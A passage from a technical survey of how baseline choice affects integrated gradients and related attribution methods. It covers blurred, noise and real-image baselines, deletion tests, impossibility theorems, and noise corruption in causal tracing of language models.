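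Xu and colleagues did this for an ImageNet classifier. Most of the score for a steel arch bridge built up as σ went from 6 to 3, while most of the score for a Maltese dog built up between 3 and 0. Bridges and dogs fill about the same share of the frame in these photographs, so a plausible reason for the difference is that telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail. The result also shows how hard it is to choose one σ for a blurred baseline. Blurring at σ = 3 would remove most of the evidence for the dog's breed but keep most of the evidence for "bridge", so integrated gradients would divide up only the remainder of the bridge's score.

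The argument for a path made of blurs is that it should only destroy features, never add any. Scale-space theory, a branch of image processing, formalizes this as a condition called causality, under which local peaks in brightness must not rise and local dips must not deepen as the blur increases. Gaussian blur is the only smoothing that meets this condition as well as requirements of symmetry and consistency across scales. Fading to black creates no new peaks or dips but can deepen existing dips. Blending with noise creates new peaks and dips, which Xu and colleagues blame for spurious marks around a starfish in attribution maps made with a noise baseline.

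This guarantee covers only brightness, so a network can still detect new objects in a blurred input. Xu and colleagues tested the method on a sound classifier by blurring a violin recording. As the blur grew, the classifier's output changed from violin to synthesizer, singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence. The recording contains no singing bowl, but the researchers count this sequence as a sign of a natural path because each of these sounds is smoother than a violin.

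They also compared paths on 5,000 photographs from 100 classes. For each photograph, they took the last wrong class the network predicted before the right one and measured its distance from the right class in a tree of word meanings. The distance averaged 8.59 steps for Blur IG and 9.17 for a random-noise baseline, a small difference in the predicted direction.

A stronger example is a carton that the network correctly classified as eggnog. Blur IG highlighted the printed label, while integrated gradients with a noise baseline highlighted the top of the carton. Xu and colleagues then looked at containers of similar shape and colour without such a label, and the network classified them as water jugs. This supports the blur map with evidence from the network's predictions rather than from the map's appearance, though it is a single example.

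### Whether full blur is a baseline under another name

Xu and colleagues say that Blur IG eliminates the need for a baseline. Their own instructions suggest otherwise. Software cannot integrate from infinite blur, so the user has to pick a maximum level, and Xu and colleagues say that it should be large enough to leave an image without information. That is what a baseline is for. The chain rule that proves completeness for the straight path works here too, and the scores add up to

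$$\sum_i \mathrm{BlurIG}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\text{most blurred}})$$

If the most blurred image still gets a high score, Blur IG leaves that part of the output unexplained, as in the half-blurred detector.

Enough blurring also produces a familiar baseline, an image of a single colour. The colour depends on how the software fills in the pixels beyond the photograph's border, which the blur has to include in its averages. If the software treats them as black, the photograph turns black as the blur gets stronger. If it mirrors the photograph at the border, the photograph fades to its average colour. The path starts from this single-colour image, and how a given network responds to it is an open question.

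Blur IG improves on a constant baseline in two respects. First, with mirrored borders, the exact maximum blur hardly matters as long as it is enough to flatten the image, because further blurring changes no pixel and adds nothing to any score. Second, a pixel of the average colour can get a nonzero score. On a straight path from the average colour, the pixel would never change, so its score would be zero. Blurring can lighten it as white neighbours mix in and later return it to its original colour, and its score is then zero only if the effects of these changes cancel.

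None of this makes a difference in the two-pixel detector. Removing the blur moves the pixels along the straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), and each pixel gets a score of 0.5, the same as with a mid-grey baseline.

On real photographs the path does matter, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the blur path has its own bias, towards shape. For a photograph of a baboon, Blur IG emphasised the outline of the head and limbs, while a black baseline emphasised the lighter parts of the animal. When they ran integrated gradients with a greyscale copy of the photograph as the baseline, the map concentrated on the pink face and rear. A greyscale copy is a poor way to represent the absence of the baboon, because it removes only the colour, but for the same reason it is the best of the three references for finding out what colour contributed to the prediction.

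## Baselines drawn at random: uniform noise, Gaussian noise and real images

Black, blurred and maximum-distance baselines each provide one fixed image to compare with the photograph. With a random baseline, one can draw many images, either noise or real photographs, and average the scores.

### Two kinds of noise

The uniform baseline gives every colour channel of every pixel its own random value, with all valid values equally likely. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* proposes it as a remedy for the bias of blur towards edges, since a random value doesn't depend on the neighbouring pixels. The Gaussian baseline instead adds noise to the photograph itself:

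$$x' = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each channel moves up or down, typically by about σ. The photograph becomes harder to recognise as σ grows. The article truncates the noise to the valid range, so for very large σ the Gaussian baseline approaches the uniform one.

A single noise image can still match the photograph by accident. For the two-pixel detector, f = max(0, background − object), with its black whale on a white sea, suppose the draw is (0.1, 0), with the background first. The object pixel is 0 in both images and scores zero, exactly as with a black baseline, while the background scores 0.9. Other draws divide the credit differently:

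| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Background score | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw: (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One draw: (1, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| One draw: (0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Average over all uniform draws | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Mean of all uniform draws: (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A uniform random baseline rarely matches a pixel in a real photograph exactly, but it often comes close. The chance that a draw lands within 0.05 of the pixel's value is 10% for most pixels and 5% for a black or white one. In a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, between 2,500 and 5,000 pixels are therefore very unlikely to get a high score.

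Noise baselines can still produce useful rankings. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) compared five baselines for integrated gradients on ResNet-50. They tested each ranking by replacing the highest-scoring values first and averaging the probability of the original class over the whole process, so a lower average means a better ranking. Of the five kinds of replacement they tried, uniform noise was the best or joint best baseline for three and second best for the other two.

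### Averaging the scores

The simplest remedy for accidental matches is to draw more baselines and average the scores, since a pixel that matches one draw will probably differ from the next. If D is the distribution of baselines, the average is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

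*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* introduced this method under the name expected gradients. The second form replaces the integral over the path with an average over random path positions α, so one average covers both the baselines and the path. Completeness still holds, but the scores now add up to the output on the image minus the average output on the baselines:

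$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x')\big]$$

This is enough to find the detector's averaged scores. The average of max(0, background − object) over independent uniform draws is 1/6, which leaves 5/6 to divide between the two pixels. Their roles are symmetric, so each gets 5/12.

Averaging the scores over uniform draws gives a different result from scoring once against the average baseline, which is mid-grey, with every pixel at 0.5. The totals differ because the detector outputs 0 on mid-grey but a positive value on the half of the draws in which the background is brighter. Scoring once takes much less compute, but it explains how the output on the input image differs from the output on mid-grey, rather than from the average output over the draws.

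The two procedures agree when the model is linear. Its slope s for a pixel is the same everywhere, so the averaged score is s times the pixel's distance from the mean baseline value. Under uniform noise, a mid-grey pixel therefore scores zero on average, as it did with the average of black and white baselines. Averaging removes the accidental zeros, but to the extent that the network behaves linearly, it still misses pixels at the mean baseline value.

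This matters more for the Gaussian baseline, whose mean is the photograph itself (apart from the truncation). Suppose the detector receives a dark grey whale on a light grey sea, (0.8, 0.2), and σ is 0.05. The detector outputs 0.6 and is linear throughout this neighbourhood, so its average output on the noisy images is also 0.6. Both pixels therefore score zero on average, even though the output depends on both. With so little noise, expected gradients has nearly the same weakness as the plain gradient, because it uses only gradients taken close to the image. It can explain the prediction only if σ is large enough to change the average output.

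### How many draws

Software estimates the double average by drawing k pairs of a baseline and a path position:

$$\hat\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(x_i - x'^{(j)}_i\big)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x'^{(j)} + \alpha^{(j)}(x - x'^{(j)})\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each pair takes one gradient calculation, the same as one step of ordinary integrated gradients. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that the sum converges more slowly, so the same number of samples leaves a larger gap in the completeness check. For the detector, a single term of the object's score has a standard deviation of about 0.31 around its true value of 0.417. The typical error after k samples is therefore 0.31/√k, or about 0.014 with 500 samples, and halving it takes four times as many samples. With an evenly spaced sum along one path, doubling the number of steps is usually enough to halve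 the error.

Random sampling reduces computation when researchers use attributions to train a network, for example by penalising it when neighbouring pixels get very different scores. Integrated gradients would need dozens or hundreds of extra gradient calculations at every training step. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* reports that expected gradients needs only one sample per image, because the errors average out over many training steps. In one pass through the data, every training image serves once as a baseline.

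### SmoothGrad and independent pixels

Expected gradients with a Gaussian baseline closely resembles SmoothGrad, an older method that Smilkov and colleagues designed to reduce speckle in attribution maps. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the image, computes a map, repeats this with new noise and averages the maps.

To see the connection, substitute x′ = x + ε into the formula for expected gradients. The difference x − x′ becomes −ε, and the point on the path becomes x + (1 − α)ε. One term of each method's average is then

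$$\text{expected gradients: } -\varepsilon_i\, \frac{\partial f\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{SmoothGrad: } (x_i + \varepsilon_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}$$

SmoothGrad and expected gradients both average gradients at noisy copies of the photograph. SmoothGrad always adds the full noise, whereas expected gradients adds a random fraction of it. The SmoothGrad variant here also multiplies each gradient by the input, while expected gradients uses a different factor. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* omits the minus sign from the first formula, which would reverse the sign of every score but doesn't affect the paper's maps because they show absolute values.

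The same article uses the connection to suggest why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. Both kinds of noise vary each pixel independently of its neighbours. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a network can rely on one pixel from a group and ignore the rest. Independent noise breaks up such groups, so the network can no longer rely on a single pixel. The scores may then spread over the whole group, which would make the map smoother. The article does not test this explanation.

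Because its pixels are independent, a noise baseline removes large shapes but adds strong fine texture. The average of uniform noise over a block of 10 × 10 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the image is almost flat grey at a coarse scale. At the scale of single pixels, it has far more contrast than most photographs.

Adding SmoothGrad improved integrated gradients in recent tests. It lowered the deletion score that Schut and colleagues use, where lower is better, from 0.060 to 0.033 on ResNet-50 and from 0.118 to 0.075 on a vision transformer. However, it raised the score of their own method, which moves pixels from the baseline to the image in random groups, from 0.014 to 0.023 on ResNet-50. The benefit depends on the method being smoothed, so a smoother map is not necessarily more accurate.

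### Training images as baselines

Real images can also represent unknown pixels. Supervised learning already assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution, so baselines can come from it too. In practice, this means drawing them from the training set, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* does. Each baseline then has the usual relationships between neighbouring pixels.

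*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the benefit of using training images as baselines with handwritten digits altered so that the brightness of the top-left corner encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients with training images as baselines highlighted the corner. A black baseline would always give the black corner of a 0 a score of zero. Most training images have brighter corners, so using them as baselines allows the black corner to get credit for being dark.

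Larger comparisons give less clear results. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks with synthetic, correlated features, mostly by small margins. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* reports a p-value of 0.00007, which assumes the benchmarks are independent, but they are different scores of the same kind of experiment.

*FRInGe* compared the two methods on photographs, using six ImageNet networks and eight references per image for expected gradients. On all six networks, expected gradients had slightly better deletion scores but worse scores on MAS, an insertion metric that restores the highest-scoring pixels first and also checks whether the sizes of their scores match the confidence the network regains. Eight references are very few for a method that converges slowly, so these results may understate how well expected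 gradients can perform.

### From "why this class" to "why not that one"

A real image used as a baseline shows a different scene rather than the absence of one, so the scores explain why the model's output differs between the input and the baseline.

If the detector's baseline is a photograph of a white beluga on the same white sea, (1, 1), the object gets all the attribution. This is a sensible answer to why the detector responds to the black whale and not to the beluga. If the baseline is a photograph of the black whale at night, (0, 0), the background gets all the attribution, because only the sea has changed. The white and black baselines gave the same numbers, which contradicted each other because both baselines were meant to represent a missing whale. Here both results are correct, because each compares the input with a different scene.

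In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to microscope slides of tissue. A slide is too large for a network to process whole, so they cut it into patches, turn each patch into a feature vector with ResNet-50, and use a classifier to combine the vectors into one prediction. To explain a tumour slide, they use the feature vectors of patches from 30 slides of the opposite class as the baseline.

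They reject a vector of zeros as a baseline because it may have an unintended meaning to the classifier. They also reject the dataset mean, which tends to favour the dominant class, and random patches, which may come from the same class as the slide and so leave little difference to explain.

They also change the quantity that the scores divide up. If z(x) is the vector of logits for input x, their method attributes the squared distance between the logits on the slide and on the baseline:

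$$\mathrm{CIG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \big\| z\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) - z(x') \big\|^2}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{CIG}_i = \| z(x) - z(x') \|^2$$

This distance counts a change in any logit, in either direction. The scores therefore explain how far the prediction moved from the baseline's, which is slightly different from why the model predicted the tumour class. To explain that choice, one could attribute the difference between the two classes' logits.

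To test the maps, Vu and colleagues start with patches from the opposite class, swap in the slide's own patches, highest-scoring first, and record how soon the classifier gives the right label. On slides of lymph nodes with breast cancer metastases, their method scored 0.950 and integrated gradients 0.891, where 1 is the maximum. With a simpler classifier, the two scores were nearly equal (0.965 and 0.962). On one type of lung cancer, the gap was much larger (0.603 against 0.396).

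These figures are stronger evidence for the squared distance than for the choice of baseline. Every path method used the same opposite-class baseline, so the tests don't compare it with zeros or the dataset mean. Integrated gradients also gained almost nothing from that baseline on this measure, since it scored within 0.01 of the plain gradient, which needs no baseline, on every dataset and with both classifiers.

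### Objections to real images

A path between two real images starts and ends at a natural image, but the images in between are blends of the two. Halfway from a street scene to a killer whale, the network receives a faint whale over a faint street, a kind of image that was probably not in its training data. With a black baseline, the endpoint is unnatural, but the images along the path are at least darkened photographs.

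The mix of classes in the dataset also affects the scores. Suppose we draw baselines from the training set of a classifier that outputs 1 for every tumour slide and 0 for every other slide. If 90% of the training slides show tumours, the average baseline output is 0.9, and the scores for a tumour slide add up to only 0.1. If 10% show tumours, the scores for the same slide add up to 0.9. Drawing baselines only from the opposite class avoids this, but someone has to choose that class, and in ImageNet it could be any of the 999 other classes.

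*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether choosing a distribution has "simply postponed the problem" of choosing a baseline. It largely has, because the scores still depend on whether the baselines are drawn from uniform noise, training images or non-tumour slides. A distribution does make the assumption behind the baseline easier to state and defend. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that studies should report the baseline along with the attribution map.

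A more refined distribution would fill in the missing pixels with values that are plausible given the remaining ones. Schut and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, could supply these values. This would avoid double exposures, but it can give credit to pixels the network doesn't use. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the network uses only the first. When the first is missing, its value can be inferred from the second, so the two share the credit. Baselines drawn without regard to the remaining pixels, as in expected gradients, always give the unused pixel a score of zero.

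### Choosing a prediction instead of an image

*FRInGe* specifies what the network should predict at the other end of the path, instead of choosing a baseline image. Its reference is a prediction that gives each of C classes the same probability, 1/C. This idea comes from Tan's work on maximum entropy.

Probabilities add up to 1, so their square roots form a vector of length 1, and every prediction corresponds to a point on a sphere. The method first finds the shortest arc on this sphere from the network's actual prediction to the uniform one. It then starts from the photograph and changes it in small steps so that the network's predictions roughly follow the arc. It collects gradients along the way, as integrated gradients does.

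Many different images can produce a uniform prediction, and some of them look almost exactly like the original photograph. In one example, following the arc by the most direct changes made the network much less certain but barely changed how the image looked, and the resulting map was speckled. *FRInGe* therefore adds terms that favour smooth images and smooth changes, which reintroduces an assumption about what images look like, this time through the path. On ResNet-18, the full method's MAS insertion score was 0.597, compared with 0.399 without the smoothing terms and 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients. The version without smoothing did worse than integrated gradients on five of the six networks.

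With smoothing, the full method had the highest MAS insertion score on five of the six networks, against ten competing methods. Blur IG did best on the simpler insertion and deletion scores, which depend only on the ranking of pixels. This may be partly because those tests replace pixels with blurred ones. *FRInGe* took between 4.7 and 22.3 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps, and on ResNet-18 a single image took 55 seconds instead of 3. A less compute-intensive version, which compares the explained class only with all the others combined, had better deletion scores on five networks.

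The path doesn't always reach its target. On ResNet-50, the final prediction was on average about as uncertain as an even choice among 88 classes, while the target was an even choice among all 1,000. This was without the cap on step length, which usually increases the mismatch. When the path falls short, the scores add up to the change in output between the photograph and the point where the path stopped. A user can replace the uniform reference with a prediction that favours a chosen alternative class, which would turn the explanation into a comparison between classes, as with the tumour slides.

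## Testing baselines by removing pixels

Every baseline has an argument in its favour and at least one known failure, so an experiment to pick the best one would be useful. The usual candidate is a deletion test, also called an ablation test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels. If integrated gradients with a given baseline assigns the highest scores to the pixels the network relies on, removing them should make the output for the correct class fall quickly.

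### Removing the highest-scoring pixels

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applies this test to Inception V4 and 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly. For each baseline, it ranks the pixels of every photograph by score, replaces the top k, and plots the logit of the correct class as a fraction of its original value. A lower curve counts as better. One version replaces the pixels with the mean, and the other replaces them with pixels from a blurred copy of the photograph, using the same σ of 20 as the blurred baseline.

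Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well, but only when blur also replaced the removed pixels.

The neighbours of a removed pixel still reveal much of its value, so the article adds a second test that removes a box of pixels around the centre of mass of the attribution map. In this test, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. This is probably because photographers tend to put the object in the middle, where the centre of mass of a random map also lies.

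The article does not name a best baseline. It used 500 samples for every method, although averaging over many baselines requires more. It also describes its values of σ as somewhat arbitrary.

### The replacement is another baseline

Removing a pixel means putting some other value in its place. This value, the fill, is a reference of its own, so a deletion test judges one choice of missingness by another. The two-pixel detector, f = max(0, background − object), shows what can go wrong. For the black whale on a white sea, a black baseline ranks the background first and a white baseline ranks the object first. The winner depends on the fill:

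| Fill | Output after removing the background | Output after removing the object | Winning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | Black |
| White | 1 | 0 | White |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |

For a linear model, we can prove that the fill always favours its own baseline. If f(x) = Σ w_i x_i + b, replacing pixel i with the fill value c_i lowers the output by

$$w_i (x_i - c_i)$$

This is also the score that integrated gradients gives pixel i when the fill is the baseline. The effects of separate removals add up, so removing the pixels with the highest scores first lowers the output fastest, and no other baseline can produce a better ranking.

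For f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the image (0.4, 0.6), removing the first pixel by setting it to 0 lowers the output by 0.8, and doing the same to the second lowers it by 0.6, so the first pixel should be removed first. If removed pixels are set to 0.5 instead, removing the first raises the output by 0.2 and removing the second lowers it by 0.1, so the second pixel should be removed first.

Real networks are not linear, and a baseline that matches the test's fill does not always do well. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran deletion tests on five tabular datasets, including credit-card transactions and emails, with random noise as the fill. The uniform noise baseline still often struggled to beat a random one, as did the maximum-distance baseline. Constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines and samples of the training data generally did better, though none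 was best in every case. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise and maximum-distance values lie too far from real tabular data. Uniform noise had been among the best baselines on photographs, so a ranking from one kind of data may not hold for another.

Deleting pixels also produces images unlike those the network was trained on, so the output may fall because useful pixels are gone or because the edited image is unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the two effects. They delete the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, train a new network on the edited images, and measure how much accuracy drops.

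Retraining makes the edited images familiar to the network, but correlated features can still make the test misleading. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. An accurate attribution method ranks the first feature highest, but when that feature is removed, the new network can learn to use the second and lose almost no accuracy, so the test would give a poor score to a correct map.

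### Eleven fills and 14,000 explanations

Picard and colleagues measured how much the choice of fill matters. They scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50 classifier with 11 fills, including black, the mean colour, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. Their main aim was to compare attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, but comparing baselines raises the same problem.

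They scored the deletion test by the area under the output curve, where smaller is better. They also used an insertion test, which starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. Under deletion, the ranking of the attribution methods changed a great deal with the fill, so a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing a suitable fill.

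Picard and colleagues also prove that the problem exists for linear models. When removed pixels are set to zero, the best ranking follows w_i x_i, which is the integrated gradients attribution with a zero baseline. In their second case, they add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. This changes the output by w_i/2 on average, whatever the pixel's value, so the best ranking depends only on the weights. They conclude that the plain gradient, which equals the weights, is optimal in this case. The direction of their ranking appears to be wrong, since the noise brightens pixels on average and the output stays lowest if the pixels with the smallest weights are perturbed first. But the best ranking of the same pixels in the same model still differs between the two cases.

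Insertion's ranking of methods on ResNet-50 changed much less with the fill, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution for the network. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly make the image look familiar again. That would explain the stable ranking, but it would not make insertion a good measure of pixel importance. On a vision transformer, insertion depended more on the fill than it did on ResNet-50.

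They propose a fill made for each network. An optimiser searches for an image x that brings the activations h(x) entering the network's final layer as close to zero as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \|h(x)\|^2$$

If these activations reach zero, only the constant terms of the final layer determine the logits. To keep the image from becoming too unnatural, the optimiser holds the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and changes only the phases, which determine where light and dark areas fall. The resulting images look very different across networks, which supports the view that no single image is empty for all of them.

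Picard and colleagues prefer this fill to one from an image generator that paints in plausible content. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the test removes the snow, the generator is likely to paint more snow, so the image still contains the evidence the classifier uses.

The optimised fill balanced removing information against keeping the image in distribution better than the other fills did. Part of this advantage comes from how the fill was built, because the optimiser acts directly on the activations that determine the logits, which were also used to measure information. The search is also not guaranteed to find the best image. If someone used the optimised image as both baseline and fill, the linear argument would apply again.

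### One network and three baselines

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. It uses DiffID, which combines the two measures:

$$\text{DiffID} = \text{insertion area} - \text{deletion area}$$

In the paper's main ImageNet test, for example, integrated gradients on ResNet18 had an insertion area of 0.256 and a deletion area of 0.097, so its DiffID was 0.159 (higher is better). The subtraction should cancel distortions that affect both curves equally. But when Picard and colleagues tested the same difference under another name, with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods, the ranking of methods still depended on the fill.

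The results for the three baselines were:

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Each method did best with a different baseline, so even a single test on a single network does not show which baseline is best. The paper also does not specify what replaced the removed pixels. Blur may therefore have done well with plain integrated gradients because it is a better baseline, or because the removed pixels were replaced with something similar to the blurred image.

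Spectral integrated gradients depends least on the baseline because of the path it takes. It treats the difference between image and baseline as a matrix and splits it into simple patterns by singular value decomposition:

$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term is a pattern formed by the outer product of one column and one row, and σ_i is its strength. The path adds the strongest patterns first and the weakest last, with some overlap between them. The strongest patterns usually contain the large shapes. Plain integrated gradients adds all the patterns at the same rate. Guided integrated gradients instead moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step.

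The spectral path can also give credit to a pixel that matches the baseline. For example, in a two-by-two image with three white pixels, one black pixel and a black baseline, the strongest pattern alone gives the black pixel a brightness of 0.45, and adding the second pattern brings it back to 0. Since the pixel changes along the way, its score can be nonzero. This may be one reason a zero baseline does less harm on the spectral path than on a straight path, although the paper doesn't test this.

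The choice of baseline also affects how much the spectral method appears to improve on plain integrated gradients. With a zero baseline, its DiffID is 2.2 times as high, but with a blurred baseline it is only 3% higher. The paper's main comparison uses a zero baseline for both methods. The paper also finds an advantage for the spectral method in other tests, including ROAR on small colour photographs, but those tests do not vary the baseline.

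### Judging maps by eye

Choosing the baseline whose maps best outline the object is no substitute for these tests, because the network may not recognise the object in the way a person would. For example, a network can classify the handwritten digits with a label hidden in the corner using only the label. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares two maps for the network trained on these digits. The map from expected gradients highlights the corner, while the one from an edge detector followed by a blur outlines the digit.

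Most people would prefer the outline, but the edge detector never uses the network, and the network relies heavily on the corner. The map that looks worse is therefore more accurate. Tests that check whether the highest scores fall inside a box drawn around the object have the same weakness, because they would also give a better result to a map that misses the corner.

Another common check compares the maps of a trained network with those of a network with random weights, on the assumption that a good method should produce different maps. The article gives a counterexample using a second set of altered digits, in which noise scattered across each image encodes the label. Expected gradients produced nearly the same maps for a network with over 99% accuracy and for an untrained one, even though the trained network could use the noise to predict the label.

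These checks are all substitutes for comparing a map with the correct one, which nobody has. Activation patching has a similar problem with components. One response is to build small models whose workings are fully known. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of such models, still has to calculate its correct scores relative to a baseline, which is zero unless otherwise specified. Sarpong and Commey call this dependence mathematically necessary, because the scores divide up a difference between two outputs. A user who fully understands the model still has to choose which difference to explain.

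### What the impossibility theorems prove

A user could instead ask a more specific question, such as whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at such questions in the worst case, and that the choice of baseline does not generally help.

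Their main theorem applies to every method that is both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory.

The core of the proof fits in a model with one pixel. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel 0.8, and consider two models:

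- Model A rises from 0 to 0.9 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.7, and then to 1.1 at 0.9.
- Model B rises from 0 to 1.1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.7, and then falls to 0.9 at 0.9.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual pixel, so completeness gives the pixel a score of 1 in both. But brightening the pixel raises A's output and lowers B's. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels, because we can build models that respond only to that pixel.

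Now suppose a user has a rule for flagging models like B on the basis of the score. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it flags any model that behaves like B near the image. Its specificity is the lowest probability with which it leaves any model like A unflagged. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing by coin flip, without using the model, scores 0.5 on both, which is the best trade-off available. The same holds for other local questions, such as whether the output depends on a watermark in an X-ray.

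The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the baseline must have some chance of lying outside the range of pixel values that the question concerns. A black baseline meets this condition for any pixel that is not close to black. If the pixel is exactly black, the theorem does not apply, but integrated gradients then gives it a score of zero whatever the model does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks can do this when the local behaviour is piecewise linear. The assumption fails for linear models, whose scores do reveal how the output responds.

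This worst-case result leaves open whether the scores are more reliable for trained networks than for the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the scores against the networks' responses to small changes. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. A baseline of all zeros generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum, but both were often near chance. On the three image datasets, the plain gradient and other local methods did no better. The image tests were demanding because they measured the effects of single pixels, which are seldom large.

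This doesn't make the scores wrong as a division of f(x) − f(x′), but we can't safely use them to answer a different question, such as what would happen if a pixel changed slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating that question precisely and then testing the network on changed inputs. If the output can't change faster than the input, their formula implies that five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in one pixel can move the output by more than 1%. For ten pixels together, a success rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials, and the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

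## Gaussian noise as the corrupted run, from GPT-2 to BLIP

Like an attribution baseline, a corrupted run needs something to replace the missing information, and many researchers use Gaussian noise. They often add it to vectors inside the model instead of to pixels, because the practice began with language models, whose inputs have no pixels.

### Three standard deviations of noise

To find out where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the city of the Space Needle, Meng and colleagues added independent noise to every number in the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens (words or parts of words):

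$$h' = h + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N\big(0, (3\sigma)^2 I\big)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the embeddings over a body of text, so the noise has nine times the variance of the embeddings. They repeated each run with ten draws of noise. Across 1,000 facts the model completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%.

Restoring clean activations then pointed to the middle layers at the subject's last token. The effect came mostly from the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Restoring ten neighbouring MLPs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the lost probability. Restoring ten neighbouring attention sublayers, which move information between tokens, recovered only 1.6 points at the same token. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs store the facts.

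They also checked whether the result depended on the noise. With a standard deviation of only σ, the clean and corrupted runs were too similar to locate anything. A Gaussian baseline with a small σ has the same weakness. Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ worked but gave smaller effects, perhaps because its standard deviation is only about 1.7σ. Noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings also worked but gave smaller effects. The pattern stayed much the same when they also corrupted the token after the subject.

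These checks vary the noise or extend it to another token, but none replaces the subject, the Space Needle, with another real landmark.

### Noise against a swapped word

Zhang and Nanda made that comparison, using symmetric token replacement as the alternative to noise. This method swaps the key tokens for similar ones of equal length. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, for example, still gives the model an ordinary sentence. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts and used each prompt once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of 49.0%.

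They restored the MLPs of five neighbouring layers at a time, at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly near layer 16, as in the earlier result, but with token replacement the peak hardly stood out. The noise peak was two to five times as high as the token replacement peak, depending on how many layers they restored together, and switching between probability and logit difference did not remove the gap. The evidence that a few middle layers handle factual recall is therefore much weaker with token replacement.

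Noise does not always exaggerate peaks, however. Zhang and Nanda also prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with two solved arithmetic problems and a third to solve. They corrupted the two numbers in the third problem with noise or replaced them with other random numbers. Replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction, but the two methods gave nearly the same results for multiplication.

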